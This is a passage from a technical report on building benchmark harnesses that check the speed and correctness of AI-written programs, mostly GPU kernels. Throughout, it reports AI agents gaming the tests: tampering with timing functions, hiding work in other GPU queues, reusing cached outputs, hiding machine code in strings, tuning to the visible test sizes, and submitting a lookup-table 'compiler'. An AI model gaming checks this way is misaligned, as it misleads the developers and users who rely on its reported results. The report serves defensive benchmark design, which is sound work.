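| Timed calls use | Cache that compares contents | Cache that compares addresses | Search from both ends |
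|---|---|---|---|
| Same graph, same address | 5,000× | 5,000× | 2× |
| Same graph, new address | 5,000× | 1× | 2× |
| New graph, same address | 1× | wrong answers, no credit | 2× |
| New graph, new address | 1× | 1× | 2× |
| Same graph, new process | 1× | 1× | 2× |

Putting a new graph at the same address is the most useful of these arrangements. A cache that looks up results by the graph's contents no longer saves time, and one that looks them up by address returns the old graph's result, which fails the correctness check. The only extra work is copying the new graph into place while the clock is stopped.

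The harness also needs to clear the memory that will hold the answers, which it can do by filling the output block before each call with values that cannot be right, such as NaN ("not a number"). A program that writes nothing then returns those values instead of an answer left over from the reference program. If the candidate allocates its own output memory, the harness must also overwrite recently freed blocks or run the reference program in a separate process. Filling the output block adds one write per call, and it does not stop the candidate from reusing copies it has made.

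Clearing the hardware caches between runs makes timings comparable, but it doesn't stop a program from caching, because an answer stored in the GPU's main memory survives the clearing. A GPU holds recently used data in a fast memory called the L2 cache, so a second run on the same input can be quicker because the data are still there. The harness can push them out by writing a large block of zeros. Writing 256 megabytes takes about 0.03 ms on a GPU that moves 8 terabytes per second. It is harder to decide whether a cleared cache is realistic, since in a real model the previous operation has often just produced the input. Whether or not the designer clears the cache, both programs must get the same treatment.

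### Set-up time and the answers from the timed run

A program can also raise its measured speedup by moving work from the timed calls into the set-up. Suppose a task specifies one road map and many queries, and a program spends 2,000 ms processing the map, after which each query takes 1 ms instead of 50 ms. If set-up is not timed, the speedup is 50×. With set-up included, the speedup is 0.025× for one query, 2.4× for 100 and 42× for 10,000. No single figure is right for every user, so the benchmark's designer has to state how many queries a typical user would make, or report the set-up time separately. If the test is short, counting all the set-up time penalises any program that takes a while to compile.

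The last step is to check the program's answers from the timed run. If a benchmark tests correctness in one run and speed in another, it doesn't show that the program did the same work in both. The second set of tasks in *PerfArena*, 10 programs from a long-running comparison of programming languages, has this problem. The harness checked the programs' answers on small problem sizes and timed them on much larger ones, where it checked only that each program ended without an error.

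Rua and colleagues later compared the outputs of all 735 accepted programs at full size and found two that were wrong. Grok 4.6 wrote both, one in Java and one in PHP, to simulate the motion of the planets. Both programs started Jupiter in a slightly wrong position. This changed the system's initial energy by 0.00000007, well within the tolerance of 0.000001, so they passed the small check. After the 15 million steps of the timed run, the error in the energy had grown twentyfold, to 0.0000014.

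Nobody gained any speed from this mistake, but a program that skipped work only on large problems would have passed in the same way. Comparing the timed output would have caught it with little extra computation, because the harness had already run the program. For jobs with large outputs, the harness can keep a random sample. It should save the outputs during the run and compare them only after timing ends, and the candidate program must not be able to tell which ones will be kept.

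A program can give right answers to new, full-size problems without doing the intended work. One of the 10 tasks is meant to exercise memory by building many binary trees, and it asks for a checksum of each. Four programs calculated the checksums from a formula and built no trees. They ran 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that built them. They stored nothing between calls, so a rule against caching doesn't apply to them. Rua and colleagues excluded them from the ranking. A designer who wants the trees built has to say so in the task description, or ask for an output that programs can't compute without building them.

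### The harness of SOL-ExecBench

*SOL-ExecBench*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, combines most of these defences. Its harness compiles and runs each candidate in a separate process, so that one candidate can't affect the next, and stops any that takes longer than 300 seconds. The reference program runs elsewhere in advance, and the harness passes the reference answers to the candidate's process for comparison. This keeps a candidate from picking up leftover data from reused memory, although the correct answers still end up in the candidate's process.

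The harness checks correctness in several trials with different random inputs, which catches programs that compute once and then skip the work. It also rejects infinities, undefined values and outputs that are all zero when the reference's are not. It accepts only ordinary, fully computed tensors, which excludes placeholders whose values are computed after timing ends.

An AI judge first reads the source code. The harness then fixes the GPU's clock speed and makes 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials. Before every timed run, it clears the L2 cache and copies the inputs to a new address, 256 bytes further along in a reserved block. An ordinary copy might not be enough, because it could land in the same memory as the last one. The harness also counts the program's threads, waits for work hidden in other queues on the GPU, and confirms that the timing functions are unchanged.

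NVIDIA tried the harness on its own AI agents as they wrote fast programs for the benchmark. The checks and the judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. Only 67 of these reused a stored output, while 259 calculated with less precise numbers than the task required, 134 tampered with the timing functions, and 100 hid work from the timer in another queue. These counts are a lower limit on what the agents tried, because they include only what the defences caught.

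The protection can also disadvantage honest programs. The harness forbids using several GPU queues at once, which is a legitimate way to overlap work, although NVIDIA expects the loss to be small for the heavy computations in language models. The harness also relies on PyTorch's standard memory manager, which can hold on to freed memory. This can put other kinds of program at a disadvantage on problems that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

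The copied inputs have new addresses but contain the same numbers (the second row of the table above), so a cache that recognises contents, perhaps from a handful of values, would still find its stored answer in every timed run. NVIDIA relies on the AI judge to catch such programs, but some agents had already hidden compiled machine code inside text strings, where someone reading the source can't follow it. Writing new random numbers into the inputs before each of the 150 timed runs would defeat such a cache without anyone having to read the code.

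## Choosing fresh problems for the correctness check

New random inputs catch a program that reuses cached answers, but they don't catch one that ignores road lengths if all the roads are equally long in both the timed problems and the new ones. The designer therefore has to choose how the problems in the correctness check will differ from the timed ones, and keep the AI system from learning or guessing that choice.

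### Writing the generator

A generator is a program that turns a seed, the starting number of a random sequence, into a problem. In the route-finding benchmark, it would produce a graph, the length of every road, and a start and end point. The same seed always gives the same problem, so the designer can repeat a failed test exactly.

The task description limits what the generator may produce. If it says that road lengths are positive, a negative length is an unfair test. If it doesn't say what a program should return when no route exists, the designer should settle that in the description before testing it. Within these limits, the designer can vary four properties:

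| Property | Timed graphs | Fresh graphs | A fault this can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | every road is 1 km | lengths from 0.1 to 500 km | ignoring the lengths |
| Size | 1,024 places | 2 to 5,000 places | working space for only 1,024 places |
| Distribution | about four roads per place | a few places with hundreds of roads | a list with room for eight roads per place |
| Structure | a route always exists | some places are cut off | a search that never ends |

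Some fresh problems should be the same size as the timed ones and differ only in their values, so that the check can catch fingerprinting like that in GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel.

Sizes within one problem often depend on each other. Two matrices can be multiplied only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows, so a generator that drew every dimension independently would mostly produce invalid problems. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a generator that draws each shared dimension once and derives the shape of every input from it. Varying the sizes exposes kernels that process data in fixed blocks and mishandle any leftover data at the end.

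The reference program must also be able to solve every problem. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference on all 1,000 combinations of task and hidden input set, and dropped the two on which it failed or returned infinite or undefined values. One was the cumulative product with every input tripled, where the running product becomes too large for the number format. GPT-5.5's kernel for that task stops once the product reaches zero, and this was the only version that would have made it work through nearly every row in full. Because a rejected problem can be informative, the designer should replace it with a milder one of the same kind, such as one with inputs close to 1.

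A reference can also run without errors but give inaccurate results. The generator in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* comes with a reference that calculates in higher precision than the kernels under test. If a reference is too slow for large problems, the designer can test a property that every correct answer has. For example, doubling every road length must double the length of the shortest route. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* builds its whole check from twelve such properties, several of which need no tolerance.

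Before using the check, the designer should try it on programs known to be right or wrong. The generator that varies shared dimensions caught all 9 faulty kernels in a test collection and passed all 15 correct ones. That shows the check can separate the two groups, but its designers put the collection together themselves, so the result doesn't show what share of unfamiliar faults it would catch.

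As a last step, the harness should store the finished candidate program, take a seed from the operating system's random number source, and only then generate the problems. The AI system can't have seen problems that didn't exist while it was writing the program, so the designer can even publish the generator's code. But a fixed seed in that code would undo the protection, because anyone could run it and get the same problems. To rank several programs fairly, the designer can wait until all of them are final and test them on the same problems. The harness should save the seed and the full input of every failure so that others can confirm the result, and it needs a new seed for the next round.

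### New draws and new kinds of problem

Changing only a generator's seed produces new problems of the same kind. These expose a program that looks up stored answers, but not one whose shortcut gives correct answers for everything the generator produces. Budanaz and colleagues therefore needed a second generator to catch the programs that searched the middle third of a list first. To get a new kind of problem, a designer has to change the generator's settings or write another generator.

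KernelBench-Verified, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, varies the input values in its correctness check. KernelBench's standard test draws them from between 0 and 1. The new harness runs each kernel on those values and on three copies of them, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1 respectively. Large numbers can overflow, very small ones can lead to division by almost zero, and negative ones test parts of a calculation that positive inputs never reach. Input shapes and whole-number inputs stay the same. A kernel that fails on any of the four sets counts as incorrect and drops out of the average speedup. The harness measures speed only on the original inputs.

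The negated inputs caught the most failures. The other two altered sets caught only about 30% of those and mostly found different ones. One of these was in a GPT-5.5 kernel that rescales groups of numbers to a common spread. It calculated the spread by subtracting two nearly equal quantities, which saves a pass over the data but can lose most of the accurate digits. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the tripled ones and 0.089 on the smallest ones. This was a well-known numerical mistake, but new draws between 0 and 1 would probably never have revealed it.

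KernelBench-Verified adds hidden tests and times PyTorch in its faster mode. Together, these corrections lower GPT-5.5's average speedup over all tasks from 1.43× to 0.88×, mostly because of the faster PyTorch baseline. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by applying the corrections one at a time. On tasks that chain several operations, adding the hidden tests after the faster baseline lowered the average only from 0.88× to 0.85×. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they alone cut the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90×.

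Even the drop from 1.37× to 1.17× depends heavily on one program, the ReLU kernel with its 374× speedup. The average is a geometric mean over about 100 tasks, and removing that kernel alone would lower it to about 1.29×, which accounts for two-fifths of the drop. A count of tasks better shows how widely the hidden tests mattered. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven AI models had a kernel that passed the standard check but failed a hidden test. Of those 35 tasks, 26 were single operations.

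The four input sets are fixed and public, so an AI system could write a kernel that works only on those. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model could read each kernel, look for weaknesses and write inputs to expose them. They also changed the prompt for four tasks on which a suspicious kernel had passed the hidden tests, removing the input-generating code and exact dimensions and leaving only a description of how each input is laid out. The new kernels didn't have the earlier faults. But four tasks is a small sample, and some of the faults might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the original prompt.

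### New sizes and new combinations

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), AMD's benchmark for AI coding agents, tests the agents' code on new input sizes. The agents received 196 tasks, each with several input configurations that they could see while they worked. For each task, a separate AI agent read the kernel and its tests and wrote eight more configurations, which the tested agents never saw. These included dimensions of 1, sizes several times larger or smaller than usual, primes such as 37 and 4,003, extremely long and narrow matrices, and sizes from real language models.

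The harness ran both the original program and the optimised one on the new configurations. If the original failed too, the configuration was outside what the task supported, so the main measure counts only tasks on which the original passed. When agents improved an existing kernel, their kernels stayed correct on 90.9% to 100% of those tasks, depending on the agent and the programming language. The range was 59.7% to 90.3% when agents wrote a kernel from scratch to replace PyTorch code.

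Many of the failing kernels contained a size copied from the visible tests. One kernel for a neural-network layer had a speedup of 9.6×, but it had room for only 32 rows and stopped with an error when it received 64. A user would notice that error, but might miss the one in another optimised kernel, which ran normally on a new input shape and returned numbers off by as much as 4.70.

Varying one property at a time can still miss faults that appear only when properties are combined. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this in larger programs such as databases and compilers. It scores programs by the share of tests they pass and does not measure speed. The agents could see tests that mostly cover one feature each. The held-out tests combine those features but require only what is already in the task description, and a reference implementation passes both sets. A much higher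 pass rate on the visible tests therefore suggests that a program handles those tests without fully meeting the task description.

One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It joined tables in one piece of code and grouped rows in another, so it couldn't group rows by a column that came from a join. Most gaps between visible and held-out scores had causes like this. Deliberate cheating was rare, but it produced some of the largest gaps. One agent built a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search chose the table because its visible score was higher.

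Held-out tests can also miss problems, so a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct. Even a large test collection can miss a whole kind of problem. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed its developers' tests on more than 900 valid C programs. It scored 83.3% on SpecBench's held-out compiler tests, mainly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. In the route-finding benchmark, a similar invalid input would be a request for a place that isn't on the map.

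### What a search does to settings it never measures

Gallego's study of August 2026 shows what can go wrong when an AI system works towards a speed score. Of 53 faster programs, 16 didn't keep their gain on a new configuration. Ten of the 22 tasks come from the scientific suite in *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), and the other 12 are cryptographic. Nearly every task has three measured configurations and one held-out configuration. The prompts didn't encourage cheating. After each attempt, the harness gave the model its program's correctness result and its speed on each measured configuration. It ran the held-out configuration after the search had ended and never reported the result to the model.

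Apart from the two programs that had no room to improve, Gallego sorted the 16 into three types of failure. Gallego also added a fourth type for programs that passed the held-out test only because the task description had revealed it.

| Type of failure | Programs | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only for the measured settings | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
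| Wrong answers in code the search never ran | 2 | cryptographic lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | wrong answers |
| Method suited only to the measured data | 3 | sorting points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Code written for a disclosed held-out setting | 4 (counted as passes) | hashing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× |

Tuning for the measured settings often meant adding a branch to the code. One cryptographic task adds up products of several functions, and every measured configuration had two functions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for exactly two functions, which it described as "the benchmark case". With three functions and a different number system, the program fell back on untuned general code, and its speedup dropped from 8.14× to 0.90×.

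The task description prohibited fixed configuration values in programs. The program read the number of functions while it ran, as instructed, and then branched on it. Gallego concludes that rules in a prompt don't prevent this kind of tuning, and the example supports that conclusion for rules about how code is written. When Gallego ran the task again, the new program had no such branch, but a different part of its code was tuned for the measured settings. It reached 5.3× on the measured configurations and 0.89× on the held-out one.

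Wrong answers can come from very small mistakes in code that the search never runs. In the cryptographic lookup task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote separate code for a second number system, and a constant of about 9 billion in that code was off by 5. No measured configuration ran the code, so the search could not detect the error. GPT-5.5 took a similar approach with the right constant, and its code had a speedup of 27.2× on the held-out configuration. In a statistical sampling task from Gallego's scientific suite, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent all other cases to the 32-dimension version, which gave wrong answers for 24 dimensions.

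A program can depend on the test data without any branch. In the bucket task, a program sorts points into buckets and adds up each bucket. The measured data filled the buckets evenly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned each bucket to a single worker, which handled its points one after another. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points went to one bucket, so most workers were idle while one did much of the job. The design is reasonable for even data, and someone reading the code might well approve it.

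### Secret settings and guessable settings

A held-out configuration is a useful test only if the AI system hasn't been given it. Three of Gallego's 12 cryptographic task descriptions disclosed theirs by mistake. One mentioned that the final test would use the SHAKE128 hash function, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's winning program contained a branch specifically for those settings. Its held-out speedup of 15.7× was real, but it doesn't show how the program would perform on undisclosed settings.

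Gallego then reran the three tasks with each of the three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out settings removed from it. With the original description, four of the nine winning programs contained code for the held-out configuration. With the settings removed, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced such code. The models had evidently taken the settings from the description.

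It is less clear how much the leak inflated the results. Seven of the nine programs passed the held-out test with the leak, and eight of nine passed without it. On a task from the encryption standard Kyber, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68× once the settings were removed, and Gallego takes this as proof that the leak hid a weakness. But on the same task, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.54× to 2.17×, and Claude Opus 4.7 went from wrong answers to 2.29×. Each combination was run only once, so these differences may only reflect which program each search happened to find.

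Removing a setting from the task description doesn't help if the AI system can guess it. In another of these tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote code for several output lengths, including the held-out length of 32 bytes, which the description no longer mentioned but which is standard in published cryptography. The guess did no harm in this case because the program was fast for all the lengths it covered.

The risk depends on how many values are possible. Kyber's arithmetic uses the modulus 3,329, and related standards use 8,380,417 and 12,289. A program with a branch for each of these three moduli covers most of what a designer is likely to choose. If the designer draws a problem size at random from 100,000 possible values, a program with three branches has a 3 in 100,000 chance of covering it. Gallego proves a general form of this argument for programs that single out particular values.

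Sizes are also guessable if the designer picks round numbers. For two grid simulations, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. Testing at held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two, exposed both programs. Gallego therefore advises designers to avoid the usual sizes.

An unpredictable size does not protect against a program that treats all sizes below 2,000 differently, or one that relies on evenly spread data, because neither depends on knowing the exact size. The designer has to cover the whole range of sizes and also change the distribution of the data, as in the bucket task.

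A designer can keep the problems secret and still be open about the method. Younesian and colleagues withhold their configurations but publish the script that generates them. An AI developer can learn from the script that the test will include prime sizes and very narrow matrices, but not which ones. The developer could prepare by writing a program that handles all of them, which would make the program better.

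### Whether tuning to known sizes is fair

Designers disagree about whether fresh problems should include new sizes. Zhang and colleagues keep the sizes fixed, as KernelBench does, to allow kernels specialised for those sizes. In one of their examples, the data have 64 channels, and GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel with a loop limited to 64 steps. This limit lets the compiler write out all the steps in sequence and keep the intermediate values in the processor's fastest storage. The kernel runs 2.2× faster than PyTorch but would give wrong answers with 128 channels.

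Both AI judges in that study called this kernel a hack. Zhang and colleagues overruled them, because the task specifies 64 channels and a human expert would use the same technique. In their view, testing other sizes would measure how well a kernel works when the sizes change instead of how well the AI system optimised it.

A held-out test that checks only correctness can miss slowdowns. In Gallego's results, all nine programs that the searches had tuned for the measured settings gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, but eight were slower there than the program the search had started from. Gallego therefore advises measuring speed in the held-out test too.

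The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. KernelBench specifies one shape per task, while Gallego's descriptions require a program to work with whatever settings it receives at run time. A kernel that handles only 64 channels can meet a KernelBench task that specifies 64 channels, but it doesn't meet Gallego's requirement. The designer should state the range of sizes a program must handle and which of those sizes it should be fast on, then draw fresh problems from that range.

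If the range is wide, the designer can still reward tuning by reporting each size separately. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks answers on random inputs and corner cases, then measures running time for each shape. A program tuned for one shape gets credit for that shape, and a slowdown on another still shows in the results. A candidate can also keep the starting program's code for sizes it hasn't tuned, which would have avoided most of the slowdowns Gallego found in programs with special branches.

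A speed test on new settings also needs a sensible pass mark. Gallego required a gain of at least 5%, which no program can achieve if the starting program already runs at the hardware's limit. If a program only had to be no slower than its starting point, 12 of the 16 would still have failed, two because they gave wrong answers and 10 because they were slower, a few of them by 5% or less.

Differences that small are hard to measure. In Gallego's earlier work on the scientific suite, speed on a single held-out size, measured as a share of the hardware's limit, could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions because the chip's temperature and cache contents had changed. Gallego therefore remeasured the starting program and the optimised ones in a single session and compared only those results.

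A kernel that is fast on every size may still make little difference in use. In an earlier study included with *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents optimise 43 kernels and then put the results into full neural network training runs. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster on its own but the training run was not. They count all of these cases as reward hacking, which is too broad. If a kernel accounts for 2% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens the run by only 1%, and timing noise can easily hide that. The figure also includes kernels that failed during training. A correctness check run in that setting could have caught these.

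## Deciding how many problems to run and how closely answers must match

A benchmark designer who can generate fresh problems must still decide how many each program has to solve and how far an answer may differ from the reference. Wrong programs pass if there are too few problems or the tolerance is too loose, and correct ones fail if the tolerance is too tight.

### How many problems it takes

Suppose a route-finding program gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of the graphs the generator produces. It gets one random graph right with probability 1 − p, and n independent graphs right with probability

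(1 − p)^n

A program that is wrong on 1% of graphs passes a five-graph check 95% of the time (0.99^5 = 0.951). Reducing that to below 5% requires at least 299 graphs, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

| Program is wrong on | Chance of passing 5 problems | Problems needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of problems | 59% | 29 |
| 1% of problems | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% of problems | 99.5% | 2,995 |

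Statisticians also use this formula in reverse. If a program passes n problems without a failure, the designer can rule out error rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A program that passes 300 problems without a failure therefore probably has an error rate below 1%. The rule is too rough for small n, but the exact formula still works. After five passes, as in KernelBench's standard test, it gives an upper limit of 45%.

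Many tasks are quick enough to test on a few hundred problems. The reference route-finder, for example, takes 15 seconds to process 299 graphs. If one wrong answer is enough to fail a program, the harness can stop at the first one, so badly broken programs take little time to test.

The designer should count each kind of problem separately, because a fault may appear in only one of them. If the generator divides 300 problems evenly among five kinds, each kind gets 60, and the rule of three gives a limit of 5% for each kind, compared with 1% for all 300 together.

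### When more problems don't help

If the generator never produces a problem on which the program fails, p is zero and the program always passes, however large n is. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Checker* that this is why no number of KernelBench's non-negative random inputs can expose a missing ReLU step.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is usual for GPU kernels. It tested 838 AI-written kernels from public collections. Five random inputs exposed 177 of them as faulty, and 32 exposed 179. If many kernels had been wrong on, say, 5% of inputs, the longer test would have caught far more of them, because the chance of catching such a kernel rises from 23% with five inputs to 81% with 32. Nearly all the faults must therefore have shown up on almost every random input or on almost none. One likely reason is that a single input contains thousands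 or millions of numbers, so it already runs the same code many times.

A varied set of tests, also limited to 32 calls, flagged 692 of the 838 kernels. However, 379 of the 692 failed only when the harness switched to a lower-precision number format. Most of those did not run at all in that format, and their developers had not clearly promised to support it. In the original format, the comparison is 313 kernels against 179. Choosing inputs well can also reduce the number needed. Du and colleagues found that two selected inputs per task caught 94.8% of a set of artificial faults not used to choose them, while KernelBench's five random inputs caught 82.9%.

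No practical number of random tests will find a fault hidden on purpose. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, point out that a kernel could calculate softmax correctly except when its input contains certain secret values. They argue for mathematical proofs instead, and had AI agents write kernels with computer-checked proofs for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. A proof covers every input, so no one has to decide how many to try. For 14 tasks the proofs guarantee exactly the right number, but for the other 86 they show only that the program approximates the right formula, with no limit on numerical error, including rounding.

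### Exact matches and valid answers

When a problem has only one right answer, as in encryption or whole-number arithmetic, the harness can require an exact match. This also works for operations like ReLU, which involve no rounding.

Other problems have many right answers, and the harness has to check whether the one it receives is valid. It can decompress a file and compare the result with the original, or substitute a solution back into the equations. The check has to cover the whole task. An empty list counts as sorted, so a sorting check must also confirm that the output contains every item from the input. A compression check must also limit the size of the output, or an uncompressed copy would pass.

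For the shortest route, the harness can confirm the answer without a reference program if the candidate also returns the distance from the start to every place. The harness checks that the start has distance 0 and that, for every road of length w from place u to place v,

distance(v) ≤ distance(u) + w

If this holds for every road, no route to the destination can be shorter than the destination's stated distance, because each road increases the stated distance by at most its own length. A valid route of exactly that length must therefore be a shortest one. The harness needs to read each road only once in each direction. But the extra output changes the task, because a program that searches from both ends of the route doesn't normally compute all those distances.

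### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Matrix multiplication has a check that takes far less work than repeating the calculation. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977. Suppose a candidate returns C as the product of A and B, all of them matrices with n rows and n columns. The harness picks a column r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

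A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference D between the true product and C contains a nonzero number d, say in row i and column j. Row i of D × r is then d × r_j plus a sum that doesn't involve r_j. Switching r_j from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two values.

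A small example shows the test at work:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     A × B = 19 22     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8             43 50         43 51
```

With r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Two of the four possible columns expose it.

The harness repeats the test with new bits. A wrong product has at most a (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, chance of passing 20 rounds. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the size in KernelBench's first task, the 20 rounds take about 1 billion multiplications, instead of the 69 billion needed to recompute the product directly.

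This guarantee holds for any wrong C, even one with a single wrong entry among 16.8 million, so it doesn't depend on an unknown error rate. Recomputing 300 randomly chosen entries would almost certainly miss that error. The guarantee does require the harness to pick the bits after the candidate returns its answer. Freivalds' test also covers only the product it checks, so the designer still needs enough different matrices to judge the program.

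Rounding weakens the test because it makes the two sides differ slightly even when C is correct. Suppose the harness accepts differences up to t. If the error d is larger than 2t, at least one of the two values of r_j gives a difference above t, so the 1/2 limit still holds. The test can miss smaller errors, and t must be large enough to allow for the rounding in sums of thousands of numbers.

### Why a fixed tolerance is hard to choose

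Numerical results need a tolerance because rounding depends on the order of the calculation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice to that number therefore leaves it unchanged, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 16,777,218. Fast kernels routinely change the order of additions, and the usual check allows for this by accepting each output number if

|candidate − reference| ≤ a + b × |reference|

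Here a is the absolute tolerance and b is the relative tolerance. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. Its newer version uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

An all-zero output passes when the correct answers are smaller than the absolute tolerance, which is why METR dropped such tasks. In KernelBench's softmax task, each row contains 393,216 numbers that sum to 1, so a typical output is about 0.0000025. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that an all-zero output passes 4 of the first 60 KernelBench tasks at the 16-bit tolerance and still passes 2, including softmax, at the 32-bit tolerance.

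Two of the team's AI-written softmax kernels passed for this reason. One had a speedup of 283× and wrote only 0.3% of its output. The other had a speedup of 1.741× and applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. For two days, the team considered it their best result. Martínez and Sorensen found that the same task also accepts a kernel that skips half the outputs and one that shifts every output one place to the right.

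Agarwal and colleagues now require the combined error to be below 2% of the output's overall size, and the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest output value. They also test known properties of the answer, such as each row of a softmax summing to 1. The rows of the 1.741× softmax kernel summed to 384.

A tighter tolerance catches more faults. Du and colleagues created 10,303 small faults in correct kernels, 7,384 of which they could expose with at least one valid input. KernelBench's check, at a tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9% of those 7,384. It missed only 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults, such as storing a running total in fewer digits. Precision faults matter in a speed benchmark because less precise arithmetic is often faster. The team also measured the effect of each of the two changes in KernelBench-Verified's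 correctness check. The hidden inputs raised the share of faults caught by 4.0 percentage points, and lowering the tolerance to 0.001 added another 4.5.

The right tolerance depends on the input. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, their sum is small but its rounding error is not. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found that correct versions of one 16-bit normalisation kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 0.125 on rows of numbers very close to zero. Using 0.125 for every input would hide many real faults, while using 0.00625 would reject correct kernels.

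Shi instead calculates a separate error limit for every output number. The designer writes a version of the reference that states where the program may round and in which number format, and a tool works out how much error those steps could cause on the given input. In the main tests, this method caught 116 of 124 artificial faults, while four sets of fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. The check typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel itself, which is acceptable because it isn't included in the timing. Writing the reference is harder, since a wrong statement about rounding produces wrong verdicts.

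### What stricter checks have found

Several audits have rechecked kernels that had already passed an ordinary test. Their failure rates are high, but they count different things.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes an audit of 2,638 kernels with twelve tests, ten of which applied to these kernels. At least one test was failed by 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% of all the kernels (1,043) failed in a way that did not depend on the tolerance, such as crashing or giving different results on identical inputs.

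When the tests put infinities and undefined values into the input, 868 of those 1,043 kernels returned an ordinary number where the PyTorch original returned an infinity or an undefined value. This can be serious, because undefined values often warn engineers that a training run has gone wrong, though a user whose data never contain such values would not notice. Without that test, the share of kernels with a fault that would fail at any tolerance falls from 39.5% to 8.7%, and the share with any violation falls from 62.1% to 42.9%. The task description should therefore specify how a program must handle such values.

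*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six existing checkers using 716 kernels, some built as known violations. Depending on the checker, 51.7% to 66.9% of the kernels it accepted failed the audit, excluding those the audit couldn't decide on. Most of the failing kernels gave correct outputs but called a library routine for work that the audit's rules required them to do themselves. In the two main collections, the audit found wrong outputs in only 4% to 10% of accepted kernels. The original prompts hadn't banned library calls in general, and human reviewers using a more lenient rule put the overall failure rate in those collections at 44% to 52%.

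The 4% to 10% range is more relevant than the headline figure for a designer who wants to know how often a typical check passes wrong answers. That rate is still high enough to affect a ranking, especially if the wrong programs are also the fastest.

### Programs that give different answers each time

The check described so far assumes that a program always gives the same answer to the same problem, but a program that reads memory it never filled may not. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that an AI agent wrote for an AMD GPU to multiply matrices and then apply softmax, with a reported speedup of 104.89×. The kernel needed 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than the chip offers. The GPU's software launched the kernel anyway, and the kernel returned meaningless numbers after 0.020 ms.

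Those numbers passed the correctness check because the right answers were about 0.00006, far below the tolerance of 0.001. The team became suspicious because the job requires 34 billion multiplications, many times more than the chip can do in 0.020 ms. The kernel also passed their existing defences when they tested it again.

Wafer then added a determinism check, which runs a kernel several times on the same input and requires bit-identical outputs. This catches the faulty kernel because the contents of the stray memory change between runs. The check needs no tolerance, so it works even when the correct answers are tiny. A newer version of AMD's software does not launch this kernel.

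Repeated runs can also expose a race, a fault in which the result depends on which of several threads finishes first. By the same pass formula, if a race spoils 1% of runs on a given input, the harness needs 299 runs of that input to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A tool that detects races directly can be quicker. NVIDIA's detector flagged a faulty softmax kernel that had passed KernelBench, but Martínez and Sorensen found that it also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix-multiplication kernels, probably by mistake.

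Requiring bit-identical outputs can reject correct programs. In some fast kernels, threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the last digits vary from run to run. In the audit of 2,638 kernels, 126 gave varying results, some of them perhaps only because of this harmless reordering. A designer can ban such variation in the task description, which makes some programs slower. Otherwise, the harness should allow differences between runs only up to the rounding error that reordering can cause. That limit has to be small compared with the answers, or Wafer's kernel would pass again.

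### Correct programs that fail

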